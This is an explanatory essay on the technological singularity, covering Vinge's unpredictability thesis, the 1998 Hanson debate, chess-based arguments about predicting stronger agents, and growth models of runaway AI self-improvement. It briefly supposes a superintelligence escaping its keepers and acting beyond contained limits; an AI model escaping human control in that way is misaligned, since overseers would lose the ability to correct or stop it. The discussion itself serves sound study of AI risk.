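# The Technological Singularity: Whether It Can Be Predicted, and Whether Belief in It Is a Religion

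## What "singularity" means and what one might predict about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for existing forecasts. Most people who use the term expect that intelligence to come from machines, though some have also considered enhanced human brains. Those who predict a singularity often add that nobody can predict what follows it. Writers have taken four positions on the idea. Some hold that people can foresee nothing past the singularity, and others expect a sudden break, which they compare to a sonic boom. A third group argues that the power to predict grows along with the technology, and some critics regard belief in the singularity as a religion for technologists.

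### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technology. The remark survives only through his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it in a 1958 tribute in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam wrote that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His one-sentence recollection gives no mechanism or date for the singularity and does not mention intelligent machines.

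In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations sometimes omit this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

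Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" instead of Good's "ultraintelligence" for a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. They still use his term "intelligence explosion" for the process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) applied the word singularity to this process. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes him as a science-fiction author and, until 2000, a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first "in-print fling" at the subject. In that column, quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation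 to an interstellar future impossible. An author setting a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the argument in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This intelligence might come through computers, large networks and their users, close links between people and machines, or biology. Once a greater intelligence drives progress, he argued, progress becomes much faster and includes the creation of still greater intelligence on an even shorter timescale. People would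 then have to discard their old models of the world. Vinge thought von Neumann had only had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its popular form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he extrapolated growth trends in computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045.

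Much of the argument about prediction goes back to a 1998 exchange, after Vinge's essay and before Kurzweil's book. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity tended to range too widely to examine any part of it critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 20 September they continued the argument with anyone who wanted to join on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

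The thirteen included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded an institute for research on AI risk. Good was invited but did not comment, and neither did Gunther Stent, a biologist who had forecast an end to progress. The group was sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, and this affected what it disputed. Vinge remarked that in his earlier conversations people had mostly doubted whether anyone could make a mind equal to a human one. Hanson's commentators mostly did not raise that doubt and instead disputed Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore a good source of arguments about foresight, but it does not give a fair hearing to the view that such machines will never be built.

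### The metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an expression stops giving a usable value. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero from above, and it has no value at zero. The same problem arises in theoretical models of black holes. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that these models compress the whole mass into an infinitesimal volume, where gravity approaches infinity and the equations stop giving physically meaningful results. Physicists commonly take such an infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there.

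An equation for growth can break down in this way too. Suppose that X stands for the stock of technical knowledge and that it grows at the rate

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential: every doubling takes as long as the one before, and X stays finite at every date. If φ is 2, every doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite stretch of time, and X reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up, and it happens for any φ greater than 1.

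Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews a family of such models and does not take the infinity literally. An equation may fit present growth well and still fail near the blow-up, because factors the modeller left out take over. He adds that few people, if any, think real progress could become infinite. He also complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must be a mathematical one, and to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

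That dismissal does not apply to Vinge, who said in his 1998 replies that he did not claim anything would become infinite. One commentator, Peter McCluskey, wanted to rename the idea "the transcendence", and Vinge conceded that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his label. He had wanted it to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. In a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) said he had taken from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change, and from physics the idea that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances were. This is a much weaker claim than "unknowable", a word Vinge used at other times.

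### Claims that go under one name

Bostrom began his 1998 commentary by pointing out that "singularity" covered at least three separate ideas, which he called verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that someone creates a mind beyond the human level. Unpredictability means that people can know next to nothing about what will happen past a certain date, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and change became very fast, but people had foreseen the outcome reasonably well, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that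 people would not talk past one another. Vinge replied that he regarded verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

The other commentaries show that one can accept some of these ideas without the others. More was willing to suppose that machines would leap well beyond human intelligence, but he rejected verticality. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so its effects would build up gradually. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Bostrom could imagine very fast change without any superintelligence, if engineers learned to build things molecule by molecule. He also thought people might partly foresee what a superintelligence would do, and he expected it to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Unpredictability may not require a new kind of mind. Alexander Chislenko argued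 in 1998 that the singularity had already arrived for most people, because nobody had an adequate model of where civilisation was heading.

Sandberg had sorted the idea differently, into three versions that the novelist Damien Broderick passed on in the same discussion. One is the transcension, in which people augment themselves, or copy their minds into computers, and become something completely different. Another is the inflexion point, where an S-shaped curve of progress stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The third is the prediction wall, the date beyond which a given observer can no longer say anything useful about the future.

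The inflexion point fits badly with everything else that people call a singularity, and is instructive for that reason. A standard equation for S-shaped growth is

X′ = r(K − X)X

where K is the most that anyone could ever know and r sets the pace. Knowledge grows almost exponentially while X is small, grows fastest when X reaches half of K, and then levels off. Somebody who knew r and K could calculate the rest of the curve, so an inflexion point is no obstacle to foresight. Somebody who lived shortly before it and did not know K would see only acceleration, and might well expect a blow-up.

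A prediction wall depends on the observer. A better-informed observer may be able to predict what another cannot, and the wall need not be caused by anything superhuman. Bostrom's unpredictability is the much stronger claim that nobody can have the knowledge in advance, however good their methods. The name *unpredictability thesis* is best kept for that claim.

The word has continued to gain meanings. In 2009 Sandberg listed nine from the literature and found three main groups among them, much as Bostrom had: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, AI alignment researchers now rarely use the term. Philosophers still use it. David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes the singularity as "a fundamental discontinuity in human history" after which our fate depends largely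 on how we deal with artificial agents. His definition does not mention unpredictability. Company heads use the word more loosely. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", yet he placed the moment on one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He can only have meant accelerating change, since an exponential curve has no special point.

### Four questions about prediction

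Predicting the singularity could mean predicting when it will come, how fast it will happen, whether there will be warning, or what the world will be like afterwards. A forecaster may do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

The most definite predictions about the singularity concern its timing. Good's was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's window runs to 2030, and Kurzweil's date is 2045. Naming a date requires only a model of what leads up to the event, so Vinge could date the singularity without contradicting his claim that its aftermath is unknowable.

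Forecasts differ on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a hard takeoff that lasts a few days or even hours, which he said "sounds tailor made for nightmares". He described a soft takeoff as one that takes years and might leave time to plan. In broader usage, a fast or hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow or soft one lasts years or decades. Sandberg also distinguishes takeoffs by scale, because a single machine or small group might race ahead alone, or the whole economy might speed up together. One forecaster may use "singularity" for a fast takeoff in one laboratory and another for a slow change across the world, though the two would require very different preparation.

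How much warning people get depends on more than how fast machine intelligence improves. In a simple model that Sandberg describes and traces to Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level. People are less sensitive to differences below the human range than to differences within it, so they notice almost nothing for a long time and then see what looks like a leap. In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed symptoms he expected to see before the singularity, such as the automation of higher- and higher-level jobs and, eventually, true technological unemployment. But he thought the event that set off the runaway would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

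Predicting the aftermath is a separate problem, and its difficulty depends largely on how much detail one asks for. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* points out that one can be confident a superintelligence would change a great deal without knowing what it would do. Someone might also hold a view about the long-run outcome, as Bostrom did about the colonisation of space, with no idea what year it would begin.

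The four positions are not all about the same question. The unpredictability thesis is about the aftermath, and a person can accept it and still forecast the date. The comparison with a sonic boom is about speed and warning. Someone on the ground can know what an aircraft is and still not hear a supersonic one until its shock wave arrives. The view that foresight grows with technology is about the aftermath and, to some extent, warning, since its proponents expect forecasters to see further as their tools improve. The charge of religion is about the believers, their reasons and their willingness to change their minds, rather than any of these questions, and a belief can resemble a religion and still be true. In 1998, for example, Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long line of transcendental dreams but also said he thought a singularity highly likely.

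## The case that nothing can be foreseen beyond superhuman intelligence

Most of the case for the unpredictability thesis, the claim that nobody can know in advance what follows superintelligence, comes from Vinge's 1993 essay. He did not set his argument out in steps there, but it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Once minds more intelligent than people exist, those minds will drive progress.
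2. They will think much faster than people, and also differently.
3. They will stand to people as people stand to the other animals, which cannot foresee what people will do.
4. To extrapolate past the point where such minds take over, people would have to foresee what they will do.

So people's extrapolations stop at that point, at what Vinge called "an opaque wall across the future".

### Why Vinge expected a wall

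Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. If such machines did remain tools, one could forecast a good deal by asking what people would want from them.

He explained the gain in speed by comparing how animals, people and machines try things out. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection can weed out failures, because the trials take place in the real world. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would be as great a departure from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

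Speed alone gives only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. One can reason about such a mind by asking what a person would do with more time, as Vinge did when he argued against keeping a superintelligence locked up. He wrote that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its keepers would surely find a way out within some years of its own time, which would be only minutes for the keepers. The claim that nothing can be foreseen depends on strong superhumanity, a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge found this hard to describe and illustrated it with a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

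Vinge gave some idea of how a strongly superhuman mind might differ. It might communicate over links far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of itself, and enlarge or shrink its own self-awareness. He suggested that much of what people believe about good and evil assumes separate, fairly fixed minds that exchange very little information. Even so, his argument rests mainly on the comparison with animals. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he answered that he had "only analogies to point to", and he chose the rise of humankind.

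Vinge also cited as evidence the science-fiction writers he had discussed in his 1983 column. He thought they may have been the first to find that they could not see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. They had once been able to place unimaginable beings millions of years in the future, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to them to belong to a posthuman age.

Vinge had met this difficulty early in his career. He wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Yudkowsky reproduces Vinge's account in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment that he helped found. Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines a greater intelligence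 reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

Novelists do have trouble depicting superhuman intelligence, because they have to supply what a character says, plans and invents, and no author can think of a plan that only somebody cleverer could think of. A forecaster who wants to know whether people will still govern themselves after superintelligence does not need that much detail. Vinge also kept writing fiction despite this difficulty. He set some of his later stories in the Slow Zone, where, according to his 1998 replies, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years and superhuman intelligence never arrives.

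### What a weaker chess player can predict

Yudkowsky turned the novelist's problem into a more exact claim. In Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, he holds that where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a weak player could predict, in every position and without a machine's help, exactly where Deep Blue would move. She could then play those moves herself and be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Since she is a weak player, she cannot predict its moves that well. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't either, because they had built a program that played better than they did.

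The proof is valid, but its scope is narrow. It does not apply to simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no opponent can surpass it. Even in chess, a weak player can predict many of Deep Blue's moves. She can often see that it will recapture a queen, and if it has only one legal move, she can be certain of it. The proof shows only that her predictions must be wrong often enough, or at important enough moments, to account for the difference in strength.

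A commenter on Arbital raised another doubt, asking whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact move. In principle a person could, but at one minute per position, a billion positions would take about 1,900 years. People fail to predict a stronger chess player because they lack time and computing power. They already have all the concepts they need, so chess is a poor model for the kind of strangeness Vinge had in mind.

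Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind of someone facing a more intelligent agent. As someone's opinion of a chess program rises, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose them. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people are "epistemically helpless" about beings smarter than themselves, though he was once closer to it. In 1998 he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that refuses the question, and wrote that he could not model the event.

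He had addressed the same point in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), by asking what he expects to see when he believes that Kasparov is a brilliant chess player but cannot predict his moves. His best guess at Kasparov's next move is the move that he himself thinks is strongest, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster, "Mr G". His beliefs about the two men differ in whom he expects to win.

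One reader, in *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, found nothing remarkable in this. He pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but it is easy to predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. Since a coin has no intelligence, the combination of unpredictable steps and a predictable result may have nothing to do with intelligence.

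A thought experiment on Arbital is an answer to him. In every position, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. A novice might give each of twenty legal moves 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its move at random according to your probabilities. You now have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to do far better. This would be true even if you were an excellent forecaster. If you gave 80 per cent to the move Deep Blue would choose in every position, RandomBlue would pick that move forty times in a row in only about one game in 7,500. In the other games, it would play at least one move that Deep Blue had rejected.

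You would also react to surprises in opposite ways. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you suspect that the move is better than you realized, and you expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume that the lottery picked a bad one. You can forecast the total of a series of coin tosses from the odds on each toss, but your forecast that Deep Blue will win doesn't come from your odds on its moves. It comes from a separate belief that the program selects moves because they lead to winning positions. Only someone with unlimited power to calculate could make the forecast without that belief.

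Chess poses a serious difficulty for the claim that nothing can be foreseen beyond superhuman intelligence. Vinge argues that because people cannot foresee what such minds will do, they cannot foresee what the world will be like. But people can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without foreseeing the moves. Vinge made a similar prediction himself when he said that a fast-thinking prisoner would escape, without saying how.

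Chess makes the prediction unusually easy, however, because the human player knows what the program is trying to achieve and that it has to keep to the rules. Even then, somebody who is sure of losing to Deep Blue cannot say how long the game will last or which pieces will remain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do within the game, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. A superintelligence that acted in the wider world might have no such limit, or at least none that people could list.

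A superhuman intelligence's goals might also be unknown. Yudkowsky replies that somebody who found a well-made alien machine could recognise pipes and superconducting cables as good engineering without knowing what the aliens wanted. A forecaster has no such machine to inspect, but can still use the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means, such as a supply of energy.

All this reasoning also assumes that the superhuman entity pursues goals in a way that people would recognise as sensible. In *Vico's Singularity*, the political scientist Henry Farrell calls that assumption "a kind of humanistic superstition". He compares AI rationalists to Renaissance magicians, who believed that the beings they summoned were intelligent and reasoning, and argues that they can set limits to what the beings might do only if they assume this. Farrell's objection weakens the forecast that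 a superintelligence will get what it wants. But it does little to help Vinge's case, because his prisoner also wanted something and planned how to get it.

### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge had said that people would understand the world after the singularity about as well as a goldfish understands ours. In 1998 several participants in Hanson's discussion criticized this comparison with animals. Hanson objected that it places all creatures on a single scale of intelligence, on which none can understand anything much higher up. He thought this ignored what scientists had learned about minds. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a very wide range of claims and systems that can express only a few. People belong to the first group. A goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, so its failure doesn't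 show how well a creature that can think abstractly would understand one that does so better.

Hanson added that even rather stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. He also thought it wrong to measure human understanding by what one person can grasp, since groups already manage systems that no member completely understands. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post to the Extropians list that July, he had proposed that researchers use existing concepts to imagine many kinds of possible minds, then ask when each would become possible and which would win out. This work would be futile if the most important concepts were forever beyond people, but he saw no reason to believe that they were.

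Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued along similar lines from the theory of computation. He thought many people can act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation another computer can, given enough time and memory. A mind with more speed and memory would then differ from a human mind the way a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. He called a difference "qualitative" only if it was like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no evidence of such a gap between humans and a superhuman mind. He concluded that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman being could do, "given time and data".

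That condition matters, because Sullivan allowed that beings who thought a thousand times faster than people might overwhelm them. In *Re: The Singularity*, another message of July 1998, a list member also maintained that people could understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail. But he granted that the detailed understanding might be out of date by the time they reached it, as if an old processor were trying to break codes that a much newer one changed every day. An explanation that takes a century to master can't help anyone predict what will happen next year. The argument from generality is therefore strong against the claim that people could never understand a superhuman world, but much weaker against the claim that they cannot foresee it.

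Hal Finney, who took part in the debate on the list, accepted that people might be to their successors as insects are to people. Insects probably understand nothing, but they behave as if they had a model of the world. A butterfly treats a human being as a large animal to avoid, which is a fair prediction as far as it goes, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have flourished alongside people with models just as crude. Finney inferred that people might likewise draw simple and correct conclusions about beings whose thoughts they could not follow.

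Finney's argument is the most damaging of these to Vinge, because Finney accepts the analogy and still reaches a different conclusion. But it is less comforting than it looks, because insects evolved their responses over many generations among large animals, and people would meet a superintelligence with no such history. Finney's examples are also species that did well. A butterfly can have a good rule for avoiding nets and still fail to foresee that people will turn its meadow into a car park, which matters more to it. The analogy then suggests that people could predict some things about a superintelligence correctly and still miss what decided their future.

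### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He gave reasons for his contrary intuition but admitted that several rested on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that such minds would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend a milder one. He thought it "still very credible" that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and harder to know. He had opened his replies with the same point, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

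Vinge also described a superhuman being that people could imagine fairly well. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small fraction of its activity. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, and might base its decisions on an enormous amount of unconscious work. From the outside, the being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He said he had found this more level-headed picture increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

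Hanson said he was mostly satisfied. On 7 September 1998 he wrote to the list that Vinge did not seem to mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later, after Vinge had told the list that his concept placed no restriction on what the later world could be like, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. The complaint has some merit. Hardly anybody disputes that claim, partly because it commits Vinge to so little.

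In a March 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge still said he was probably more convinced than most people that one could not see past the event horizon. A goldfish, he said, could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He added that his claim might not matter in the end if people became more intelligent along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made this point to him at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find the journey perfectly clear.

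Vinge had partly answered Moravec in the 1998 discussion, when he explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". A horizon moves back as the traveller advances, and the traveller remains the same person. A human child grew from a four-cell embryo and in a sense includes it, but few would describe the child as an embryo that has seen further. If the change is that large, it is doubtful that the person who set out is the one who arrives. Moravec's reply to the unpredictability thesis also has a simpler weakness. Even if he would have understood each stage when he reached it, that would not have helped him describe the later stages in 1982.

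### Whether anyone could steer

In 1998 Bostrom argued that anyone who believed the unpredictability thesis would have no reason to try to bring about the singularity in a desirable way. People have a reason to choose one way of building a superintelligence over another only if they think the choice affects how likely some outcomes are. If nobody can predict anything about how present actions affect the later world, no choice is better supported than any other.

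The objection shows that one cannot consistently hold the full thesis and also recommend particular ways of approaching superintelligence. It does not prove the thesis false, since people may be unable to steer the outcome. The thesis also leaves some reason to act. Someone who could see nothing beyond a certain point might still try to postpone reaching it, if she preferred the present to a future she could not judge.

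Vinge came close to doing both. In 1993 he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions and so make things happen in less harmful ways, though he compared this to starting an avalanche and doubted that the right nudge would be clear. In 1998 he wrote that if the takeoff were slow, speculation about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". Speculation could matter that much only if it might be right about something.

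The chess example shows what steering would require. Deep Blue's programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Yudkowsky extends this to an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. The builder has to approve the design before knowing what the successor will see, think or do, so it must reason in general terms that the successor will choose its actions because they serve a certain goal. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean reflection and says that work to make it mathematically precise is only slowly getting started. Even a complete theory would leave the problem of choosing the goal, since nobody has defined a good future nearly as exactly as the rules of chess define a win.

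So people could have reason to steer the outcome even if they couldn't foresee its details. They would still need some grounds for believing that a design makes certain kinds of outcome more likely, and if the unpredictability thesis is true in its full form, they can't have those grounds.

### How much of the thesis survives

Claims that the future is "unknowable" vary greatly in strength. In his 1998 commentary, Michael Nielsen counted a future as at least partly predictable if one has grounds for not treating every possibility as equally likely. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. By this standard, the claim that people can know nothing about the world after superintelligence is almost certainly wrong. Known physics excludes some futures, such as those that depend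 on faster-than-light signals. Vinge's argument does not undermine these exclusions, because a more intelligent mind would have to obey the same laws, unless people are badly mistaken about what those laws are.

It is much more plausible that some important features of that world are beyond anyone's foresight. Vinge's Principle supports this for the particular plans and inventions of a superior mind, at least in domains too complicated for perfect play. It is harder to settle whether there are also concepts that people could never grasp. Sullivan believed there were none, but he admitted that he might never know if he was wrong, since a person who lacked such a concept would not notice that it was missing. Hanson's argument that human understanding is general makes such concepts less likely but does not rule them out. Bostrom wrote that what superhuman beings' experiences feel like might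 be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to goldfish, though people might still predict much of what those beings did.

Vinge's milder claim therefore stands, though it is unclear how unusual it makes the singularity. The list member who thought a superintelligence understandable also remarked that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, nor could people in 1898 have predicted 1998. No superhuman mind had intervened in either century. Vinge replied that the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb all those earlier changes, whereas this one would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a person. This reply is only as good as the animal comparison, on which it again relies.

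Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept something like the milder claim if it allowed enough time. Over a billion years of technical progress, superhuman minds may well appear, and it is very hard to picture what they and their world would become. He considered Vinge's position radical because it compressed this into a few years after the first superhuman machine, and he thought Vinge had not shown why the change should be so fast.

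## The case for a sudden break: the sonic boom and runaway self-improvement

Vinge expected the change to be fast. When he ranked the likely outcomes for the Extropians list in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff first. He put no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage software that complicated. The comparison with a sonic boom illustrates how a hard takeoff could reach people all at once, but it does not explain why machine intelligence would grow so quickly. The case for that depends on Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

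### What a listener on the ground hears

A flying aircraft creates pressure waves that spread out at the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second near the ground. If the aircraft flies slower than sound, the waves travel ahead of it and a listener hears it coming. At the speed of sound, it catches up with the waves it sends forward, and they pile up at its nose. If it flies faster, it outruns the waves, and they merge into a cone-shaped shock wave that trails behind it. A listener below hears nothing until the edge of the cone passes, and then hears a bang.

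When the boom arrives, an aircraft flying at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) and a height of 15 kilometres is already roughly 26 kilometres past the listener. The pilot hears no boom because the cone stays behind the aircraft, though some instruments may jump as the aircraft passes Mach 1.

An aircraft drags its shock cone along for as long as it stays supersonic, so people at different points under the route hear the boom at different times. The boom does not mark the moment when the aircraft passes the speed of sound, as people often suppose.

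In the sonic boom comparison, AI progress is the aircraft, and the sound is news of that progress reaching outsiders through channels such as publications, products and official tests. If progress is slower than the news, outsiders get used to each step before the next one. They meet many steps at once if progress is faster, while the people building the machines may notice only one week's work after another.

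The comparison is weak here because a listener who looked up, or who had a radar set, would have known about the aircraft before hearing it. Light and radio waves travel much faster than sound. A laboratory could likewise tell outsiders what it was building before the results reached them. For the singularity to arrive without warning, progress would have to be faster than every way of learning about it, and aerodynamics gives no reason to expect that.

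### The infinity in the formula

In the 1920s the aerodynamicists Ludwig Prandtl and Hermann Glauert worked out how pressures around a thin wing change as its speed approaches that of sound. An engineer calculates the pressure differences for slow flight and multiplies them by

1/√(1 − M²)

where M is the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8 the multiplier is about 1.7, and at Mach 0.99 it is about 7.1. At Mach 1 the formula divides by zero and the pressure becomes infinite.

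Real pressure stays finite at Mach 1, and Chuck Yeager safely flew past that speed in 1947. Prandtl and Glauert assumed that the wing disturbs the air only slightly, so they left out terms that are tiny at low speeds. Those terms become significant near Mach 1, so the formula stops being valid before the pressure it predicts reaches infinity.

The shock wave is real, though, and so is the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound. Most sonic booms raise the air pressure on the ground by less than 100 pascals, about a thousandth of normal atmospheric pressure. The strongest on record, from a fighter flying at a height of 30 metres, raised it by 7,000 pascals, or about 7 per cent.

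Sceptics are right to treat an infinity in a growth equation as a fault in the equation, but that fault doesn't rule out an abrupt change. The Prandtl–Glauert formula also breaks down at Mach 1, and something abrupt does happen there. Engineers needed tests and equations that included the missing terms to find out what. Similarly, the factors missing from a model of machine intelligence might prevent a rapid change, or they might only limit how far it goes.

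### How improvement could feed on itself

In his 1998 commentary, Hanson described what he thought some of Vinge's readers had in mind. An engineer works on redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter. A smarter engineer works faster, and adding another 1 per cent stays as hard as it was at the start. Each doubling of intelligence then takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time.

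Hanson doubted that the task would stay equally hard, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. If every step takes more work than the last, the outcome depends on whether the work grows faster than the engineer's ability to do it. One can write this as

dA/dt = k·A^(1+e)

where A is the ability of AI systems to improve AI, k sets the initial pace, and e is the strength of the feedback after allowing for the growing difficulty. This is the equation for the growth of knowledge given earlier, with φ written as 1 + e. Hanson's engineer, whose task never gets harder, has an e of 1. If the work needed for each step grows exactly in proportion to ability, e is zero and growth is exponential. If it grows faster than that, e is negative and every doubling takes longer than the last, although progress never quite stops.

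When e is above zero, A reaches infinity at the time

t = 1/(k·e·A₀^e)

where A₀ is the ability at the start. Take k = 1, A₀ = 1 and e = 0.5. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second takes 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each lasts about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series adds up to 2. If e is 0.05 instead, each doubling lasts about 97 per cent as long as the one before, and the series adds up to 20. If e is zero, the blow-up never comes.

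| Feedback (e) | Time for the first doubling | Ability at time 2 | Time of blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | infinite | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 8.2 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 7.4 | never |
| −0.05 | 0.71 | 6.7 | never |

The last three rows are nearly the same at time 2, and with ordinary error in measuring ability they could hardly be told apart, yet only one leads to a blow-up. Someone who estimated e at 0.05, give or take 0.05, could conclude only that the blow-up might come at time 10 or might never come. The equation shows how a runaway is possible, but it is almost useless for predicting when one would happen unless the feedback is strong or the measurements are extremely good.

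Suppose that ability starts out growing at a rate that would double it every six months. The blow-up then comes after about 1.4 years if e is 0.5, and after about 14 years if e is 0.05.

### Measuring the returns to research

The sign of e depends on the returns to research, which are how much improvement each increase in research effort produces after allowing for problems getting harder. Researchers usually call this r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles.

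Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, tried to find out whether r is above 1. They asked whether progress would speed up, even without more computer chips, once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would make the software more efficient again. If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency, and each round is quicker than the last. In the simplest version of this model, e equals 1 − 1/r, so an r of 2 gives an e of 0.5 and an r of about 1.05 gives an e of 0.05.

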